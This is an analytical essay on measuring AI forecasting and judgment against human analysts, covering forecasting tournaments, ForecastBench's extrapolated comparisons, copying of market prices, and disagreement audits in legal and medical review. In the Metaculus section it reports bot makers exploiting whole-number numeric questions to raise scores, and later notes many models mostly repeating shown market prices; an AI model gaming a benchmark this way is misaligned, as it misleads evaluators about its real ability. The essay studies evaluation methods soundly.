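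*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes a small pilot with the Brazilian Air Force in which four image analysts and three AI models took the same ten-question multiple-choice test on electromagnetic waves and antennas. The analysts could consult the manual. The test measures knowledge of the manual more than analysis, and it is so short that a model with a 60 percent chance of answering each question correctly would get at least eight right about one time in six. The analysts also wrote a reconnaissance report about an image, which is much closer to their real work, but this phase of the pilot included no AI report to compare with theirs.

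An older experiment at the US Defense Intelligence Agency compared the conclusions of four analysts and a machine about whether a particular ship was in US waters. According to Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Human Analysts In This Key Area* (2020), the analysts used four methods and the machine used two, and all of them concluded that it was. The experimenters then removed the feed from the worldwide ship-tracking system, which left mostly social media posts and other public reports. The machine lowered its confidence more than the analysts did.

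Terry Busch, who described the experiment for the agency, said the machine did "a better job of lowering its confidence", but one ship is too little evidence to show that. If reports of this kind place a ship correctly 90 percent of the time, an analyst who is 90 percent sure is better calibrated than a machine whose confidence has dropped to 70 percent.

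## What do forecasting tournaments show?

Testing whether 90 percent was the right level of confidence takes many judgments with stated probabilities and known outcomes, because a single case can't settle it. Forecasting tournaments collect thousands of such judgments. Contestants give probabilities for the same future events, and the organizers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

The idea grew out of disagreement among experts. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts held fundamentally different views of how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock began asking experts for forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong, and eventually collected about 28,000 from 284 people. *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005) reported that the experts on average did worse than simple rules,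 such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

Forecasts are useful for testing AI because the outcomes can't be in a model's training data, and contestants commit to their answers before anyone knows who is right. Good writing also can't raise a forecast's score, which avoids one of the main problems with graders' ratings. But tournaments measure how accurate an AI's forecasts are, rather than whether it agrees with human analysts.

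### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. This is the squared error from the study of slow judgments, with the actual outcome in place of a person's later opinion.

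Suppose an analyst makes three forecasts:

| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government survives the year | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| The currency loses a tenth of its value | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| The ceasefire holds until June | 90% | No | 0.81 |

The average is 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 the analyst would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. The analyst favored the correct outcome on two of the three questions, but one confident mistake outweighed both.

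Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.21 on average, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent and 0.30 for a forecast of 100 percent. Luck still matters a good deal. Even over 100 such questions, chance would typically move a perfect forecaster's average by about 0.02 in either direction.

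Brier scores are comparable only when the questions are equally hard. Someone who predicts each morning that a stable government will last the day will score close to zero without knowing anything about politics. Some tournaments also count both the squared error for "yes" and the one for "no", which doubles every score.

### IARPA's tournament and the Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams competed at first. Each recruited its own forecasters and submitted daily probabilities on questions such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. IARPA asked about 500 questions in total.

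The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore, won by so much that IARPA stopped funding the other teams after two years. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions, so its results show both how good human forecasts were and what makes them better.

A training course lasting under an hour made forecasters slightly more accurate. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, average different estimates and watch for common biases. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that trained forecasters were 6 to 11 percent more accurate than untrained ones in each of the four years.

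Working in teams helped more. Some volunteers forecast alone, while others shared information and argued in online groups. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that teams were 23 percent more accurate than individuals in the first year. This is better evidence that discussion helps than the many-analyst projects provided, perhaps because the forecasters knew they would soon find out who was right.

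After each year, the project also grouped the most accurate 2 percent of its forecasters into teams and called them superforecasters. About 70 percent of them stayed in the top group the following year, whereas most would have fallen back to average if luck had put them there.

Finally, the project used an algorithm to combine its forecasts. The algorithm gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the average further from 50 percent. This adjustment makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If five people each say 70 percent for different reasons, someone who knew all five reasons would be more confident than any of them.

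"As good as human forecasters" could refer to an untrained volunteer working alone, a team of superforecasters, or an algorithm that combines forecasts from thousands of people. Their accuracy differed so much in these experiments that an AI could pass or fail depending on which one it is compared with.

### Did volunteers beat analysts who had secrets?

People often repeat that superforecasters were 30 percent more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The figure comes from a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who attributed it to an unnamed participant in the project. The comparison involved a prediction market that the intelligence agencies ran on a classified network. People in such a market trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price works as a probability.

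Goldstein, Hartman and colleagues later compared the Good Judgment Project's volunteers with intelligence analysts on the same questions, in *Assessing the Accuracy of Geopolitical Forecasts from the US Intelligence Community's Prediction Market*. The project's best algorithm beat the analysts' classified prediction market by roughly a third, but the project's own prediction market did only about as well as the classified one. So much of the gap seems to come from how the project combined its forecasts, rather than from volunteers knowing more than analysts.

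Even the smaller claim is interesting, since volunteers reading newspapers forecast about as well as people who could read intercepted messages. But neither version compares superforecasters with the analysis that intelligence agencies normally produce. The traders were employees who chose to take part, often in their spare moments, and they produced market prices rather than written assessments reviewed by colleagues.

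Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from real intelligence reports against what had happened. The reports came from a division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat that Alan Barnes had directed, where analysts attached numerical probabilities to their judgments.

The analysts were very good at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. Senior analysts did better than junior ones. The analysts were also well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities were close to how often events occurred. Their main fault was underconfidence, and events they called likely happened more often than they predicted. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those more important for policy.

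Careful analysts can therefore forecast well in their ordinary work, but we don't know how they compare with other forecasters. The analysts wrote their own questions, and nobody outside the division forecast the same events. An AI can't fairly take the same test now, because the outcomes are years old and may be in its training data. To compare the two, the agency would have to collect new forecasts from analysts and an AI at the same time.

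### FutureEval

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which AI systems, or "bots", answer some of the same questions as ten professional forecasters. Metaculus chooses these "Pros" for their records on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

The spring 2026 tournament, which Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes, worked like this:

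1. Metaculus wrote questions that would resolve within months, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. After it dropped the faulty ones, 297 remained, and the Pros answered 99 of them.
2. The Pros had three days for each question. They could see one another's forecasts and discuss them, but the bots couldn't see any of this.
3. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half before the question closed.
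4. Metaculus ranked 173 bots on the questions the Pros had not answered, and put the ten best on a team.
5. For yes-or-no questions, it compared the median forecast of the bot team with the median forecast of the Pros.

Ranking the bots on separate questions in step 4 keeps out those that were merely lucky on the 99 shared ones.

Instead of the Brier score, Metaculus uses a head-to-head score based on logarithms. For a yes-or-no question it is

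100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are those given to what actually happened. Suppose the bots give an event 60 percent and the Pros 75 percent. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60 / 0.75), or −22. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.40 / 0.25), or +47. Zero means that the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
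|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer 2026 tournament. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 corresponds to the bots giving 49 percent to an outcome that the Pros gave 60 percent, and a score of −1.25 to the bots giving it 59 percent. The change came within a year, after four tournaments in which the bots had shown no clear trend.

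This design is strong compared with those in the previous section. The human forecasts are recent, the Pros had time to think, and the bots could not copy their forecasts. But the Pros saw one another's numbers, so their forecasts are closer to a panel's conclusion than to ten independent judgments. The Pros may also have used AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and add to their own analysis.

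The bots also benefited from being a team. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, but by summer only four did. Adding more bots did not always help, and a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

### Is −1.25 close enough?

The Pros' lead in spring was not statistically significant but, as Metaculus warns, that doesn't make the result a tie. An equivalence test would use the 90 percent interval. The published 95 percent interval implies a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the 90 percent interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8.

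The teams count as equivalent with a margin of 5 points, because that interval lies inside the limits, but not with a margin of 3 points. A 5-point difference means, for example, that the bots gave 57 percent to an outcome where the Pros gave 60. That would matter little to most decisions, but it might matter a great deal to a bank that makes thousands of bets on such probabilities. Nobody declared a margin before this tournament, so the calculation can only show what the data would support. If the gap stayed at 1.25, Metaculus would need about 300 shared questions instead of 99 to show equivalence within 3 points.

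The summer result is weaker evidence of equivalence than the spring result, even though its average scores and p-value both look more favorable to parity. The summer p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 90 percent interval runs from roughly −5.5 to 5. The result therefore narrowly fails even the 5-point test.

The averages also mix different kinds of question. In spring the bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numeric questions. There were only nine multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus advises readers not to give these differences much weight. But analysts more often conclude yes or no than give a full probability distribution for a number such as the price of gasoline, so the bots' strength on numeric questions may make the average too favorable as evidence that they match human analysts.

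Some bots have gained an advantage on numerical questions for a reason unrelated to foresight. The number of aircraft Airbus will deliver, for example, must be a whole number. Some bot makers raised their scores on such questions by putting all of their probability on whole numbers, while human forecasters had to draw a smooth curve. Metaculus now converts these questions to a different format when it notices them.

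### The Metaculus Cup

Bots also compete alongside the general public in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with new topical questions each week. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup, the first time an AI had won, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). When de Neufville looked at the standings in August, AI systems held five of the top ten places.

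The Cup is weaker evidence of parity than FutureEval, although it got more news coverage. De Neufville works for one of the competing companies but still compares such results to exhibition matches. Anybody can enter, so the best human forecasters may not take part, and those who do have limited time, while an AI can check every question every day. De Neufville describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitoring Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that an AI can do a person's week of research in half an hour.

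That is a real advantage, but the Cup doesn't show whether analysts who had read the same documents would have agreed with the AI.

### ForecastBench and the frozen baseline

The best-known claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Models answer new questions in regular rounds and receive scores as the outcomes become known. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, points out that the models' training data can't contain the answers.

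Half of the questions are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and stock prices. The rest are "market" questions from prediction platforms. The institute considers market questions the better test of humanlike skill because they often require judgment about new, one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up a lot of numbers.

Claims of parity on this test go back to at least November 2025, when *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system whose results were "statistically indistinguishable from human superforecasters". In the spring of 2026, Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) objected that all such claims from outside Metaculus rested on backtesting, in which an AI forecasts events that have already happened. Backtests are cheap and fast, but information about the outcome can leak in through the training data or a web search.

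In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems could no longer be distinguished from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On an early leaderboard for dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

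The test of whether Cassi was less accurate than the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and the same test gave values between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and Google systems. Like the spring FutureEval result, these values don't establish equivalence on their own.

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the IARPA project, replied eight days later with Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. It had several objections:

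- The human forecasts all date from July 2024, so every new AI competes against the same old snapshot.
- The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work.
- Many "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need only a database.
- Models may be copying. The institute had earlier found that the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

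Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it loses business if clients believe that AI can do as well. It also says it hasn't seen AI match its forecasters in its client work, but it admits that the sample is small, and it gives no figures. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the company argues for combining superforecasters with AI, which it also offers to clients. None of this makes its objections wrong, and anyone can check most of them.

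The institute had conceded the first objection before Good Judgment made it. In its July announcement, the institute cautioned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also promised a new round with superforecasters in the fall of 2026. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November, Alexander (2026), who had recently talked to people at the institute, still cited the July announcement as evidence of parity. By then, Good Judgment had already argued that a new round like the last one would only "reset the clock".

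The complaint that the superforecasters worked alone is fair, but the human score is the median of their forecasts, and a median cancels some individual errors even if the forecasters never talk. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* thought that using the median made the comparison unfair to the AI, because it set a single model against a group.

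Another of Good Judgment's arguments is now out of date. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that the Pros had led "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition. That was true of the tournaments published by then, but the margin fell to 1.25 points in the spring 2026 tournament, whose results appeared in September.

### How the extrapolation works

The people and today's AI systems answered different questions, which may matter more than the age of the human forecasts. A pseudonymous analysis in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) shows how ForecastBench compares them anyway. For market questions, the benchmark subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. Thirty-nine superforecasters forecast once, on 21 July 2024. On the 57 of their market questions that have since resolved, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so they beat the market by 0.0173. By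 August 2026, Cassi's system had beaten the market by 0.0220 on the later questions it answered.

The comparison assumes that beating the market by a given amount was equally hard in 2024 and 2026, which it may not have been. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes prediction markets growing into a multibillion-dollar industry within a year. If this money has made prices more accurate, beating them is now harder and the comparison is unfair to the AI. The comparison could also be unfair to the superforecasters, if the later questions happened to be ones on which markets do badly. Dominus checked one possible difference between the two sets of questions, the share with near-certain prices, and found that correcting for it changed almost nothing.

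The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the superforecasters' advantage over the market runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, and the one for Cassi's runs from 0.0055 to 0.0403. If the two estimates are independent, the 90 percent interval for the difference between them runs from about 0.016 in the superforecasters' favor to about 0.025 in Cassi's. A tester would therefore need a margin of about 0.025 to declare the two equivalent on market questions. That margin is larger than the superforecasters' estimated advantage over the market, so a tester who used it would also have to dismiss that advantage as negligible.

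### Copying the price

On ForecastBench, the market price is more than a yardstick. Forecasters see the price from ten days before the forecast is due. The institute runs its own basic models twice on the same questions, with and without that price, and Dominus compared the results on an index where always answering 50 percent scores 50 and higher is better:

| Forecaster, market questions | Index |
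|---|---|
| Basic models, price hidden | 51.5 |
| Basic models, price shown | 68.1 |
| Submitting the shown price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The basic models' forecasts had almost no predictive value without the market price, and with it the models did slightly worse than if they had just repeated it. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Dominus describes this as losing to the price they were given, but the benchmark compares entries with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate and which no entrant had been shown. Compared with the older price that entrants were given, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries, or about three-quarters, did no better than copying it would have.

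So Good Judgment's suspicion about copying fits most of the field, but it fits the leader less well, since Cassi's system scored higher than copying alone would have. The objection also applies to the superforecasters, who saw market prices on all 90 of their market questions. One wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Both sides started from the crowd's answer and competed to improve it more. After Dominus corrected for having tested 527 entries at once, neither Cassi nor the superforecasters had demonstrably beaten the market.

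Good Judgment also points to a backtest by the *Financial Times*, with precautions against leaks, on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI system matched the market but did not improve on it, and it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one meeting. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its example is September 2025, when they kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100 percent while the market stayed in the low 90s. They were right, but a forecast of 92 percent would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, so their extra confidence barely improved their score. If the Fed had not cut rates, they would have scored 1.

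An AI that repeats a good market price gives its user an accurate number, which is enough for some purposes, but it isn't doing what an analyst does. Intelligence agencies ask their analysts about matters that no market covers, such as whether a particular general is loyal, and an AI that had scored well by copying prices would have no price to copy. A tester can find out whether an AI depends on the crowd by running it with and without access to prices, as the institute does with its basic models. FutureEval hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, but that doesn't stop a bot from looking up a betting market's price for the same event.

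### Equal scores, different forecasts

Even when neither side copies anything, equal accuracy says little about agreement. Suppose a team of analysts and an AI forecast four events:

| Event | Happened? | Analysts | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coup succeeds | No | 10% | 40% |
| A ceasefire holds | Yes | 60% | 90% |
| A bank fails | Yes | 90% | 60% |
| A tariff takes effect | No | 40% | 10% |

Both sets of forecasts have a Brier score of 0.085, yet they differ by 30 percentage points on every question. A minister deciding whether to evacuate an embassy would get very different advice about the risk of a coup depending on which set they used.

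Something like this may have happened in FutureEval. The Pros beat the bots on 64 percent of the spring questions, usually by a little, but lost some of the others by a lot, so the average scores were nearly equal. If each side had been equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would have occurred only about 1 percent of the time. The Pros may have been more confident than the bots, which raises a score slightly when the forecast is right and lowers it a lot when it is wrong. Or the bots may have found decisive information that the Pros missed. The scores are consistent with both explanations, which have opposite implications for whether an analyst would have accepted the bots' forecasts after seeing the reasons for them.

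Metaculus could use its existing forecasts to measure how closely the bot team agrees with the Pros. For each question, it could compare the gap between the bot team's probability and the Pros' with the gap between two halves of the Pro team. Because the Pros saw one another's forecasts, the two halves would be closer together than independent forecasters would be, which would set too strict a standard for the bots. Having the Pros record a first forecast before they see anyone else's would fix this. ForecastBench can't yet make even a rough comparison for its current leaders, because the superforecasters never answered the same questions. The new round could change that if people and AI systems forecast the same events at the same time.

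Good scores can also hide errors that human and AI forecasters share. According to Alexander, both have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. A single miss like this could be chance, but repeated misses in the same direction are harder to explain that way.

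Most tournament questions also differ from what decision-makers ask. A government usually wants to know how sending troops would change the chance of a war, not just whether a war will start. This is a conditional forecast. About a year before Alexander's article, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. Such forecasts are difficult to score because nobody sees what would have happened if the government had made the other choice. The institute therefore uses a strategy game, *Freeciv*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again.

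## What can be learned from the cases where AI and analysts disagree?

Average scores can't show why two forecasts differ or whose reasons were better, so reviewers in a disagreement audit re-examine the cases on which the AI and the analysts reached different conclusions. They decide who was right and work out what caused the difference.

### How to run an audit

1. Collect the AI's answer and an analyst's independent judgment on every case, with probabilities and main reasons.
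2. Sort the cases into agreed and disputed, using a rule fixed in advance. For example, a case might count as disputed if the two probabilities are more than 20 points apart.
3. Take all the disputed cases and a random sample of the agreed ones, and shuffle them together.
4. Give them to reviewers who have not worked on them. The reviewers first answer from the source material alone, without seeing either answer.
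5. Show the reviewers both sets of reasons, unlabeled and in the same format, and ask for a final verdict. Let them answer "arguable" if informed people could reasonably differ.
6. Have them record the cause of each disagreement.
7. Compare the results by topic, region and stakes.

Step 5 matters because the reviewers may overlook the same document that one side overlooked. The agreed cases sampled in step 3 keep the reviewers from assuming that somebody must have made a mistake. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares two AI graders, included such a control sample.

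The causes need different remedies:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missed evidence | The analyst never opened the filing with the shared address | Give both sides the same sources |
| Different assumptions | The AI assumes that an army has full fuel stocks, and the analyst assumes they are half empty | State the assumption and test it |
| Different thresholds | Both see a 60 percent chance of fraud, but the analyst says "yes" only above 75 | Compare probabilities |
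| Misreading | The AI takes a planned missile test for a completed one | Look for the same error elsewhere |
| Ambiguous question | Only one of them counts the suburbs as part of the city | Rewrite the question and ask again |

Only missed evidence and misreading are clearly errors. In the other cases, both answers may be reasonable.

### Why agreed cases need checking too

Suppose an AI and analysts answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 150. Adjudicators side with the AI in 90 of these and with the analysts in 60. It is tempting to conclude that the AI made 60 errors, but both sides may also have been wrong together. If that happened in 4 percent of the 850 agreed cases, each side made another 34 errors:

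| | AI's errors | Analysts' errors |
|---|---|---|
| 150 disputed cases | 60 | 90 |
| 850 agreed cases | 34 | 34 |
| Total | 94 | 124 |

The disputed cases are enough to show that the AI made 30 fewer errors than the analysts, because the errors they shared cancel out. But measuring how often either was wrong requires counting the shared errors too, which raises the AI's error rate from 6 percent to 9.4 percent.

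A small sample of agreed cases gives only a rough estimate of the shared errors. If reviewers checked 100 cases and found four errors, the true number among all 850 could be from about 9 to 84. If they found 12 errors in 300, the range would be about 18 to 58. The reviewers' own mistakes also matter more here because real errors are rare. Reviewers who misjudged 5 percent of cases would report about 73 errors in the 850 instead of 34, so a second reviewer should confirm each reported error.

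*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) shows that AI judges can agree and still be wrong. Two AI judges assessed whether AI tutors had been too ready to go along with students. The researchers reviewed all 530 cases on which the judges disagreed, plus a random 100 on which they agreed, and overturned the judges' shared verdict in 10 of the 100. Many audits would have missed these errors because they review only disagreements. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical text, 95 percent of the 834 passages sent to adjudicators were sent because of a disagreement. Selecting passages this way is an efficient way to find errors, but it can't show how common they are.

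### What lawyers found

Lawyers ran some of the earliest large audits of this kind. In US lawsuits and investigations, the parties must hand over documents relevant to a request, which lawyers call "responsive." When Verizon acquired the telecommunications company MCI, 225 attorneys reviewed 1.6 million items for the Justice Department. The review took about four months and cost $13.6 million.

Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, used this review to test whether computers could do the work. Two new teams of five experienced reviewers reread the same random sample of 5,000 documents, and two companies' systems classified the whole collection. This is how each compared with the original attorneys, with kappa calculated from the published counts:

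| | Agreement | Kappa | Share of the attorneys' responsive documents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team A | 75.6% | 0.16 | 49% |
| Human team B | 72.0% | 0.15 | 54% |
| System C | 83.2% | 0.25 | 46% |
| System D | 83.6% | 0.29 | 53% |

The systems agreed with the attorneys more than the new human teams did, as measured by both raw agreement and kappa. They found about the same share of the documents the attorneys had marked responsive as the human teams did, and flagged fewer documents the attorneys had not marked responsive.

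Patrick Oot, a co-author of the study and a senior litigator at Verizon, settled the 1,487 documents on which the two human teams disagreed. He sided with team A on 796 and team B on 691, which makes the teams look about equally reliable. In every dispute one team had called the document responsive, but according to the published totals, Oot agreed only about a quarter of the time. Both teams seem to have used a lower threshold for responsiveness than he did.

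Nobody adjudicated the disagreements between the systems and the original attorneys, so the study can't show which side was right. One system had also learned partly from the new teams' adjudicated answers, though neither company saw the original attorneys' decisions.

*Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, by Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, describes a test of search technology at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Eleven teams searched emails from the energy company Enron for documents responsive to seven requests. For each request, a senior lawyer called the Topic Authority decided what counted as responsive. The organizers sampled documents that the teams disagreed about, and also documents that every team or no team had selected. Law students and professional reviewers judged whether each sampled document was responsive, and the teams could appeal any of these decisions to the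 Topic Authority.

*Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) reports that the teams appealed 2,976 of 49,285 decisions and won 89 percent of the appeals. The adjudication wasn't blind, because the Topic Authorities read the teams' written arguments for overturning each decision. The teams also had little reason to appeal a mistake that matched their own answer.

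Grossman and Cormack reexamined a sample of the overturned decisions and found that in nearly 90 percent, only the Topic Authority's answer was reasonable. About 5 percent were arguable, and in the remaining 5 percent or so the Topic Authority was wrong. Most of the disagreement therefore came from simple human error rather than the borderline documents they had expected. For example, a reviewer had rejected an email about spending the morning shredding, although the request asked for anything about destroying documents.

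The adjudicators were not fully consistent either. Grossman had been the Topic Authority for one request, and Cormack's rereading had questioned ten of her decisions. When she judged those ten documents again without seeing her earlier answers, she clearly reached the same decision on only five. The ten were the hardest tenth of the sample, so the result is a poor measure of her usual consistency, but it is a good reason for adjudicators to judge some disputed cases twice.

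### Mistakes or unclear questions?

Recent research on AI text coding suggests that ambiguity causes more of the disagreement. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) and 13 AI models classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same written instructions. The models disagreed most, with people and with one another, on the texts that people also disagreed about. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose among people and between people and AI.

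Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguity is a shared source of disagreement, and that human answers shouldn't automatically take precedence. The effect of the clearer instructions is more convincing evidence for this than the overlap between disputed texts, which is weak evidence on its own because texts with a correct answer that is easy to miss would also produce it.

These findings are compatible with Grossman and Cormack's. The TREC reviewers worked through batches of about 500 documents, so careless mistakes were likely. Nakamura and colleagues' coders were attentive, so ambiguity would explain a larger share of the remaining disagreements. Disagreements between AI and careful analysts may look more like those in Nakamura and colleagues' study.

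Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, offer a way to tell the causes apart. They reviewed five to ten disputed texts for each common type of disagreement and checked both answers against the written coding rules:

- If the rules clearly supported the human answer, the AI had made an error.
- If they clearly supported the AI's answer, or people had coded similar texts inconsistently, the human answers were at fault.
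- If the rules were unclear or contradictory but could be clarified, the rules were at fault.
- If settling the case required a new rule, the researchers had to decide what they wanted to measure.

Tai and Li rewrote a rule only when the same fault appeared in most of the texts reviewed, then tested the new wording on texts they had not used before. They tried this on news reports of political violence in Pakistan and on politicians' statements about European summits. In both cases, the revisions reduced the targeted errors.

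The European statements also show how much of a team's coding practice can go unwritten. The original coders, who had trained together, reached an alpha of 0.78, while independent coders who had only the published rules reached about 0.43. An AI that disagrees with an office's analysts may likewise be following the written instructions correctly without knowing the office's habits.

### Who turns out to be right?

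How often the AI is right in these disagreements varies widely between audits. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) compared labels from a group of AI models with the existing human labels in four datasets about factual consistency. Two of the researchers rejudged the disputed items without seeing either label. The AI was right in 28 percent of the disputes in one dataset and 62 percent in another. It was more likely to be right when its confidence was higher, and when its confidence exceeded 95 percent, it was right over two-thirds of the time. The researchers assumed that labels were correct wherever the AI and humans agreed, so their estimate that 6 to 21 percent of the human labels were wrong is probably too low.

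Humans have fared better in medical audits. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76. But that count excludes disputes where the radiologists were more evenly divided and probably less reliable.

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) reports an even more one-sided result. An AI tool and radiologists' reports differed on 546 of 650 scans, and the adjudicator agreed with the original report in all but two. The adjudicator knew which answer was the AI's, which may have influenced the verdicts. The radiologists had also seen the AI's output before writing their reports, so in most of the disputes a specialist had already had the chance to consider and reject the AI's answer. The study is useful evidence of how the tool performs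 in a hospital, but it is a poor test of independent judgments.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past scans from 45,602 women and replaced the second of two human readers with Google's AI. Pairs of specialists made the final decision when, for example, the AI and the first reader disagreed. The women's records covered the next 39 months, so the study could check the specialists' decisions against later cancer diagnoses.

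The specialists correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. They also overruled it for 93 women who did have cancer or were diagnosed later. The original screening had missed 80 of these cancers. An audit that relied on the specialists would have counted all 93 cases as AI errors.

However, the AI's answers were not always well founded. The location of the cancer was known for 84 of the women, and the AI had marked the wrong place for 36 of them. An audit that compared only the yes-or-no answers would have counted those 36 answers as correct.

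An audit can also be one-sided. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers re-examined scans that the AI had flagged and people had cleared. This is a sensible way to find cancers that people missed, but it can't find any that the AI missed.

### Patterns that an average hides

An AI can win most disputes and still lose the important ones. Suppose the 150 disputes in the earlier example break down like this:

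| | AI right | Analysts right |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 75 | 35 |
| High stakes | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 90 | 60 |

An agency that looked only at the total might replace its analysts on the questions where it needs them most. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two groups less than one time in a thousand. But when an auditor compares many topics and regions, some differences will be due to chance, so any pattern the auditor did not predict needs testing on new cases.

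Warren and colleagues found that the AI's performance may depend on the make of X-ray machine. Overall, screening with the AI detected slightly more cancers than screening with two people, but on Siemens machines its detection rate was 5.7 points lower. This could be chance, because only 35 women with cancer were screened on Siemens machines. Another plausible explanation is that these machines supplied only 0.9 percent of the AI's training images, although they make up 16 percent of the machines in the national screening program.

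### Errors that AI and people share

In the example of 1,000 questions, the AI is wrong 9.4 percent of the time and the analysts 12.4 percent. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 12 questions. Both are actually wrong on 34, almost three times as many. This could happen because both relied on the same misleading source, or because the AI learned a common mistake from human writing.

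Using a second AI to check the first is cheaper than using people, but AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote misses the right answer when most models agree on a wrong one.

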